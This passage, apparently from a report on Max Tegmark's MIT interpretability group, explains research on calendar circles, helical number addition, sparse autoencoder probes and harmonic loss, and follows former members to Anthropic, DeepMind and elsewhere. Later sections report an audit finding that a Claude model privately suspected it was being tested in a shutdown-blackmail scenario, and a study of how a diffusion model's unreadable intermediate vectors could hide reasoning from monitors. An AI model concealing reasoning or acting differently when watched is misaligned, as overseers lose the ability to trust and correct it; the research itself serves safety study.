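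Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Location can split into latitude and longitude. A dog's breed can also split, if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed. A circle doesn't split, because its two coordinates depend on each other. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.5, its vertical coordinate must be 0.87 or −0.87.

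They searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The dictionary directions d₁ to d_m are the same for every input, while the amounts z₁ to z_m vary. Training reduces the error of the sum and also penalises the SAE for using many directions at once, so most of the amounts are zero. The idea is that a language model represents a huge number of concepts, but any one piece of text involves only a few. If the method works, each direction stands for one concept that a person can name.

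A circle takes at least two directions to describe, and the penalty discourages an SAE from using them all the time. The SAE tends instead to cover the circle with many similar directions, each for a small part of it. Engels and colleagues sorted the directions of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

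A circle is a convenient way to do calendar arithmetic. Put January at 0° and let each month take up 30°. October is then at 270°, and five months are a turn of 150°. Adding them gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so five months after October is March. A network can do this with multiplication and addition, because the coordinates of the answer follow from those of the inputs:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
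sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

October has coordinates (0, −1) and the turn has coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of March.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. The researchers then changed the model's activations on the word "Monday", moving the point on the circle to another day and replacing everything else with an average, and checked whether the answer changed to match the new day. In the early layers this worked almost as well as copying in all the activations from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and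 the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The models read the starting day from the circle, but it is less clear whether the points between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's representation of Monday towards Tuesday, as it would if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. Times of day moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as times of day did. Pushing the activations along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for events such as a train. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring.

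### Adding numbers on a helix

The experiments with days and months showed where the models get their inputs, but not how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got between 77% and 98% of them right. They found that the models' activations for a number a were close to a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the pair

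cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

The circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the one with T = 10 shows its last digit. For 27 + 15, 27 is at 252° on the T = 10 circle and 15 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, or 72° after subtracting a full turn, which stands for a last digit of 2. On the T = 100 circle, the angles are 97.2° and 54°, which add up to 151.2° and stand for 42. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this method, called the "Clock" algorithm, in a small network trained on modular addition.

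To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations on that number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. Activations copied from the correct sum raised it by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary that also used nine numbers. They also traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, bring the two helices together at the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer.

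The helix explains addition well, but it did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The models therefore probably represent numbers in other ways too.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the group, connects the two lines of work. It found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, then converting the total, 14, to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model often gave the unconverted total, such as 14. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model had often computed the right total and failed only at the conversion. Its number features had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in the helix, rather than 12.

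Llama-3.1-8B has the calendar circles, but it doesn't get from August to February by rotating around the circle of months. The measurements by Engels and colleagues are still compatible with this, because they had changed only the starting day or month. They had shown that the circle supplies an input to the calculation, but the natural guess that the calculation is a rotation was wrong, at least for this model.

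### Do sparse autoencoders help?

By early 2025 SAEs were one of the most popular tools in interpretability, but researchers had no list of the concepts a model really uses to check their output against. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested them on a practical task, making probes more accurate. The two first authors were members of Tegmark's group, but they did the work in the MATS programme, which trains AI safety researchers. Neel Nanda was the main senior author, and Tegmark was an adviser.

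They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. An ordinary probe used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly. An SAE probe first converted the activations into SAE features and then used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If those features were real concepts, the SAE probe should have an advantage when the training data were poor. They therefore tried small training sets, sets with few examples of one answer, sets with wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training examples, such as text in another language.

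Kantamneni and colleagues made the comparison strict by testing whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and tested it on new examples, first without SAE probes among the choices and then with them. For wrong labels and changed test examples, where a validation set would mislead, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. With plenty of good data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of the four difficult settings either.

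For example, an SAE feature labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly but did not respond to the French translation, so its label was too broad.

Some apparent advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text instead of only the last. In the new study, using every token raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token and learn which ones mattered. SAE features also revealed that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabelled, but logistic regression found these errors too. A single SAE feature was still better than logistic regression at classifying the mislabelled sentences correctly.

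Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point rather than a general case against SAEs, but it was influential. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in 2025 that their own results and parallel work had made them less excited about research on improving SAEs.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, replied that recent tests mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may underestimate SAEs in real applications. This criticism applies only partly to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested the effect of wrong labels on all their tasks, but used test data that differed from the training data on only eight. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results for probing tasks, where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. They argue that SAEs are most useful when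 the researcher doesn't, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts, which logistic regression cannot do.

The group's own work supports this distinction. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles by searching through clusters of SAE directions, without specifying days or months in advance. For monitoring a known danger, however, the probing results suggest that the simpler tool is better.

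### Harmonic loss

Probes and SAEs are ways to interpret a network after training. Baek and Liu instead tried to change training so that the network would be easier to interpret. Baek had previously worked on the geometry of SAE features and on how networks generalise. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025), Baek, Liu and colleagues replaced the last step of an ordinary network, which turns its activations into a probability for each possible answer.

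The usual method gives each answer i a list of weights w_i and a score w_i · x, and makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For the right answer to reach a probability of 1, its lead over the other scores would have to be infinite, so training keeps making the weights larger. Harmonic loss uses the distance d_i between w_i and x instead:

p_i = d_i^−n / (d₁^−n + d₂^−n + …)

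The loss is still −ln p for the right answer. With two answers at distances 1 and 2 and n = 2, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling both distances leaves these probabilities unchanged, while a larger n raises the probability of the nearer answer. The probability of the right answer reaches 1 when its distance is zero, which the network can achieve with weights of ordinary size. Each w_i then sits at the centre of its class, so a researcher can inspect it to see how the network represents a typical example.

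The clearest benefits were on small tasks. When trained to add numbers modulo 31, simple networks with harmonic loss almost always arranged the numbers in a clean circle, while standard ones often failed to. The networks with harmonic loss also needed less data on several tasks and showed less grokking. Standard networks often failed to learn modular addition without weight decay, and with strong weight decay they learned it only after a long delay. On handwritten digits, a one-layer network was about 92.5% accurate with or without harmonic loss, but with harmonic loss its weights looked like pictures of the digits.

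There is less evidence from language models. Baek and colleagues trained two versions of the small GPT-2 model, and both reached almost the same loss on unseen text, 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 without. The harmonic version had more regular representations of word pairs such as "jump" and "jumped". But its peak learning rate was also ten times higher, so harmonic loss may not account for the whole difference. They left larger models to future work. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends the method to other measures of distance, and still describes research on harmonic loss as limited in scope.

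## Where the members went and who remains in 2026

The group's website lists five students, and four of them had finished or moved on by early 2026. One joined Anthropic and another joined Google DeepMind. The table covers these five and the other main figures. For undated web pages, the table gives the date of the stored copy.

| Person | Role, years and supervisor | Next or latest documented post | Date of source |
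|---|---|---|---|
| Ziming Liu | Doctoral student under Tegmark, 2021–2025 | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Undated, copy from May 2026 |
| Eric Michaud | Doctoral student under Tegmark, 2021–2025 | Goodfire residency in summer 2025, then the Astera Institute | April 2026 |
| Wes Gurnee | Collaborator, 2023–2024; doctoral student under Dimitris Bertsimas | Anthropic | October 2025 |
| Josh Engels | Doctoral student in Tegmark's group, papers from 2024 and 2025 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Undated, copy from October 2026 |
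| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student under Tegmark, thesis in May 2025 | Anthropic | May 2026 |
| David Baek | Doctoral student in Tegmark's group, papers from 2024 and 2025 | Same post | Undated, copy from January 2026 |
| Isaac Liao | Master's student under Tegmark, thesis in 2024 | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon University | 2025 |
| Silviu-Marian Udrescu | Co-author of AI Feynman, 2019–2020, under Tegmark's supervision | Experimental physicist, MIT | 2024 |
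| Tailin Wu | Tegmark's co-author while an MIT physics doctoral student, until 2019 | Assistant professor, Westlake University | 2024 |
| David Rolnick | Collaborator from MIT's mathematics department, 2016–2017 | Assistant professor, McGill University | 2024 |

### Anthropic: from circuits to explanations in words

Gurnee was still at MIT in May 2024 and later helped develop attribution graphs at Anthropic. These graphs are a way of extracting the circuit behind a single answer. To build a graph, researchers replace parts of a model with more readable features, similar to those of an SAE, and estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it.

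Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues then studied how the same model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). Because tokens vary in length, the model has to add up their characters to determine whether the next word will fit. Its running count lies along a curve that spans about six dimensions of the activations. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line's width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. This differs from how Llama-3.1-8B handles calendar questions, for which rotation had been the wrong guess.

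Kantamneni worked on a more direct approach, which is to ask a second model what the activations mean. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, with Kantamneni among the co-authors, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher runs the model under study on some text, copies its activations and inserts them into the oracle's prompt next to a question in plain English. Each copied list v goes in at a placeholder token, where the oracle already has activations h of its own:

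new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors h and v. The formula scales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from any layer have the same strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. A third kind required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end chip.

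One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Across four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that examines a model's internals, and on three of the four they also matched or beat the methods that only question the model.

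*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a problem with testing them. An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a right answer shows only what the model had read. The secret-word test is less vulnerable to this problem because the word appears nowhere in the text. The paper also criticises the standard training data and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

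Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so methods that both Gurnee and Kantamneni had worked on reached the audit of a commercial model. The audit also used a newer tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described in May. Activation oracles can only train on questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this by using two models. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

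1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The scale works like the R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, where 1 is a perfect result. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on ordinary summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

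During the audit, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492, but the model still reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and attribution graphs supported this.

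The NLAs also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. In one safety test, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but an explanation of its activations described the situation as a constructed scenario. Researchers cannot observe what a model believes, so they tested the method by making the scenarios more realistic, and the signs became rarer. In ordinary use of the coding tool Claude Code, the method flagged only two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations.

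The main weakness of NLAs is that their explanations contain many false details about the text the model has read, and further training did not reduce them. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and test them by other means. In one test, they edited an explanation and converted it back into activations. When they replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", the poem changed accordingly about half the time.

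Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a complement to existing interpretability techniques, especially suited to auditing. Their goal is much more modest than the guarantee Tegmark's group sought, because an explanation that is often wrong in its details can help an auditor but cannot support a proof.

Samuel Marks connects Tegmark's group and Anthropic. He wrote a 2023 paper with Tegmark on how language models represent truth, and another with Michaud on circuits made of SAE features. At Anthropic, he worked with Kantamneni on both the activation oracle study, as joint adviser, and the NLA study, as last author. The papers show that they worked together, but not that Marks recruited anyone.

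### Google DeepMind

Engels's route to DeepMind is easier to trace. Engels and Kantamneni tested SAEs in the MATS training programme under Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at DeepMind. Engels is a research scientist on the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team and a MATS mentor, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels* page. Engels now works on stress-testing alignment and on post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

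Some of this work follows directly from the MIT research. The SAE study had found that simple probes were hard to beat, and Engels and Conmy, a DeepMind colleague, co-authored a 2026 paper on building probes for Gemini, Google's main model. Other projects are about where a model's behaviour comes from. In informal updates listed on Engels's Alignment Forum page, the DeepMind team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

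The largest of these projects is about a threat to one of the simplest safety methods, reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. People or other programs can do this with most advanced language models because these models reason step by step in ordinary words before they answer. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, instead starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that nobody can read directly.

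Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured how much reasoning this could hide. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through something a person can interpret. If the lists of numbers are unreadable, DiffusionGemma has a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they are readable, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

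So a great deal depends on whether someone can read the lists. Each one is a blend of the vectors that stand for individual tokens, weighted by how likely the model thinks each token is. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the list is

0.7 × (vector for "cat") + 0.3 × (vector for "dog")

In practice the blend includes the whole vocabulary, and its many small weights could carry hidden information. Engels and colleagues removed that possibility by keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 0.03. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

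They used 800 prompts from real conversations to check what the remaining tokens were. Tokens that passed the probability cutoff were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Many of the eight most likely tokens made no sense, because late in the process the model often gives nearly all the probability to its first choice and the other seven are arbitrary. DiffusionGemma's written reasoning was also about as useful for monitoring as Gemma 4's.

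Reading the intermediate guesses does not fully explain how the model reaches its answer. Every position can change at every revision, and later words can influence earlier ones, so the reasoning may not follow the order of the text. Engels and colleagues found early examples of this, and they also warn that the reassuring result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which pushes the lists towards the vectors for real words. A model designed differently, or one trained heavily on outcomes alone, might be much harder to read.

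Critics argue that safety-minded staff should leave such companies. The best argument for staying is that it gives researchers access that outsiders lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, could examine Opus 4.6 before its release and trace a fault to its private training data. Access matters less for open models, which outsiders can study using the code and several trained NLAs that the team released.

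### Research institutes and universities

Michaud was a resident at Goodfire in the summer of 2025, where, according to his CV, he studied how curved features affect the way SAEs improve with size. An SAE can use many directions to represent one curve, as with the calendar circles, so a larger dictionary does not necessarily contain more concepts. He wrote up the work with Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath.

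By April 2026 he was at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. While there, he and 13 co-authors wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), a manifesto for the kind of research he had done at MIT. The paper argues that a theory of how networks learn is emerging, and proposes calling it learning mechanics. Researchers can measure every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and its makers know the exact rule that updates it. The paper attributes the difficulty of building a theory to complexity, since simple rules and messy data interact to produce behaviour that is hard to predict.

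They point to several kinds of progress, including simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly and regularities that recur in very different systems. They compare neural scaling laws to Kepler's and Snell's laws, which also described simple patterns before there was a full explanation. They liken mechanistic interpretability to a biology of deep learning, and learning mechanics to a physics of it. The paper argues for a research programme but does not supply the theory, which they say should start from first principles and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. Michaud's quantization model only partly meets this standard because its record on exponents is mixed.

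Liu has continued with the same questions in Beijing. Tsinghua University's *Ziming LIU* page divides his research into science for AI, science of AI and AI for science, close to the three parts he had used at MIT. His future interests include the science of large models and networks that can change shape. A March 2026 copy of Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group* page lists two other members. The group wants to develop AI that can learn from a few examples and adapt quickly, and hopes to do so by a route other than making models ever larger. It also wants to use AI to study emergence, or how complicated behaviour arises from many simple parts, which it connects with problems such as high-temperature superconductivity. The representative papers on the page all date from 2025 or earlier, so they show more about the work Liu brought to Tsinghua than about what the new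 group has done.

Liao's best-known work since MIT also does without large models and datasets. At Carnegie Mellon he and Albert Gu built CompressARC, which they describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles. Each has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). It has no training before it is given a puzzle, whereas most AI systems are first trained on large amounts of other data.

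For each puzzle, the network starts again with random weights and searches for the shortest description that reproduces all the grids it is given. A description that uses the hidden rule is shorter than one that lists every square, so compression favours the rule. The network then fills in the missing grid. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Large models had already scored far higher, but the result is interesting because it shows that a small network can find some of the rules from the puzzle alone, without training on other examples first. Wu and Tegmark's AI physicist used a similar principle, favouring the theory that took the fewest bits to write down.

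Wu is now at Westlake University in Hangzhou and still works on AI for physics, developing programs that simulate and design physical systems. In *Compositional Generative Inverse Design* (2024), Wu, Maruyama and colleagues trained a model on simple cases, then combined several copies of it to design more complicated ones. When they used it to design two wing sections with low drag, it placed them in formation, like birds flying together. Rolnick also moved into applications and helped found Climate Change AI, an organisation that promotes the use of machine learning against climate change.

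After working on symbolic regression, Udrescu moved to laboratory research with Ronald Garcia Ruiz's group at MIT, studying radium monofluoride, a molecule with a short-lived radioactive nucleus. Radium nuclei can be pear-shaped, which magnifies the effects of tiny violations of nature's symmetries. Measuring these effects precisely requires cold, slow molecules. Lasers can cool a molecule only if it absorbs and emits light many times and keeps returning to the same few energy levels. In *Precision spectroscopy and laser-cooling scheme of a radium-containing molecule* (2024), Udrescu, Wilkins and colleagues measured the energy levels of radium monofluoride precisely enough to work out which laser colours should cool it.

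### The group in 2026

The group's website does not reliably show its current members. A copy from January 2026 still lists Liu, Michaud and Kantamneni, who all finished their MIT degrees in 2025, as well as Engels. Baek is the only listed student with no documented move. The site lists no newer students. Michaud's own website lists no papers with Tegmark after 2025.

Tegmark's stated aims have changed less than the membership. In September 2026 his Future of Life Institute profile listed mechanistic interpretability and "guaranteed safe AI" as his recent AI safety research, along with a separate project that uses machine learning to detect bias in the news. The Tegmark AI Safety Group is also interested in game theory. An AI that faithfully obeys its user can still do harm if the user's own incentives are bad, so the group wants to find rules that would give people and companies a reason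 to use AI for the common good.
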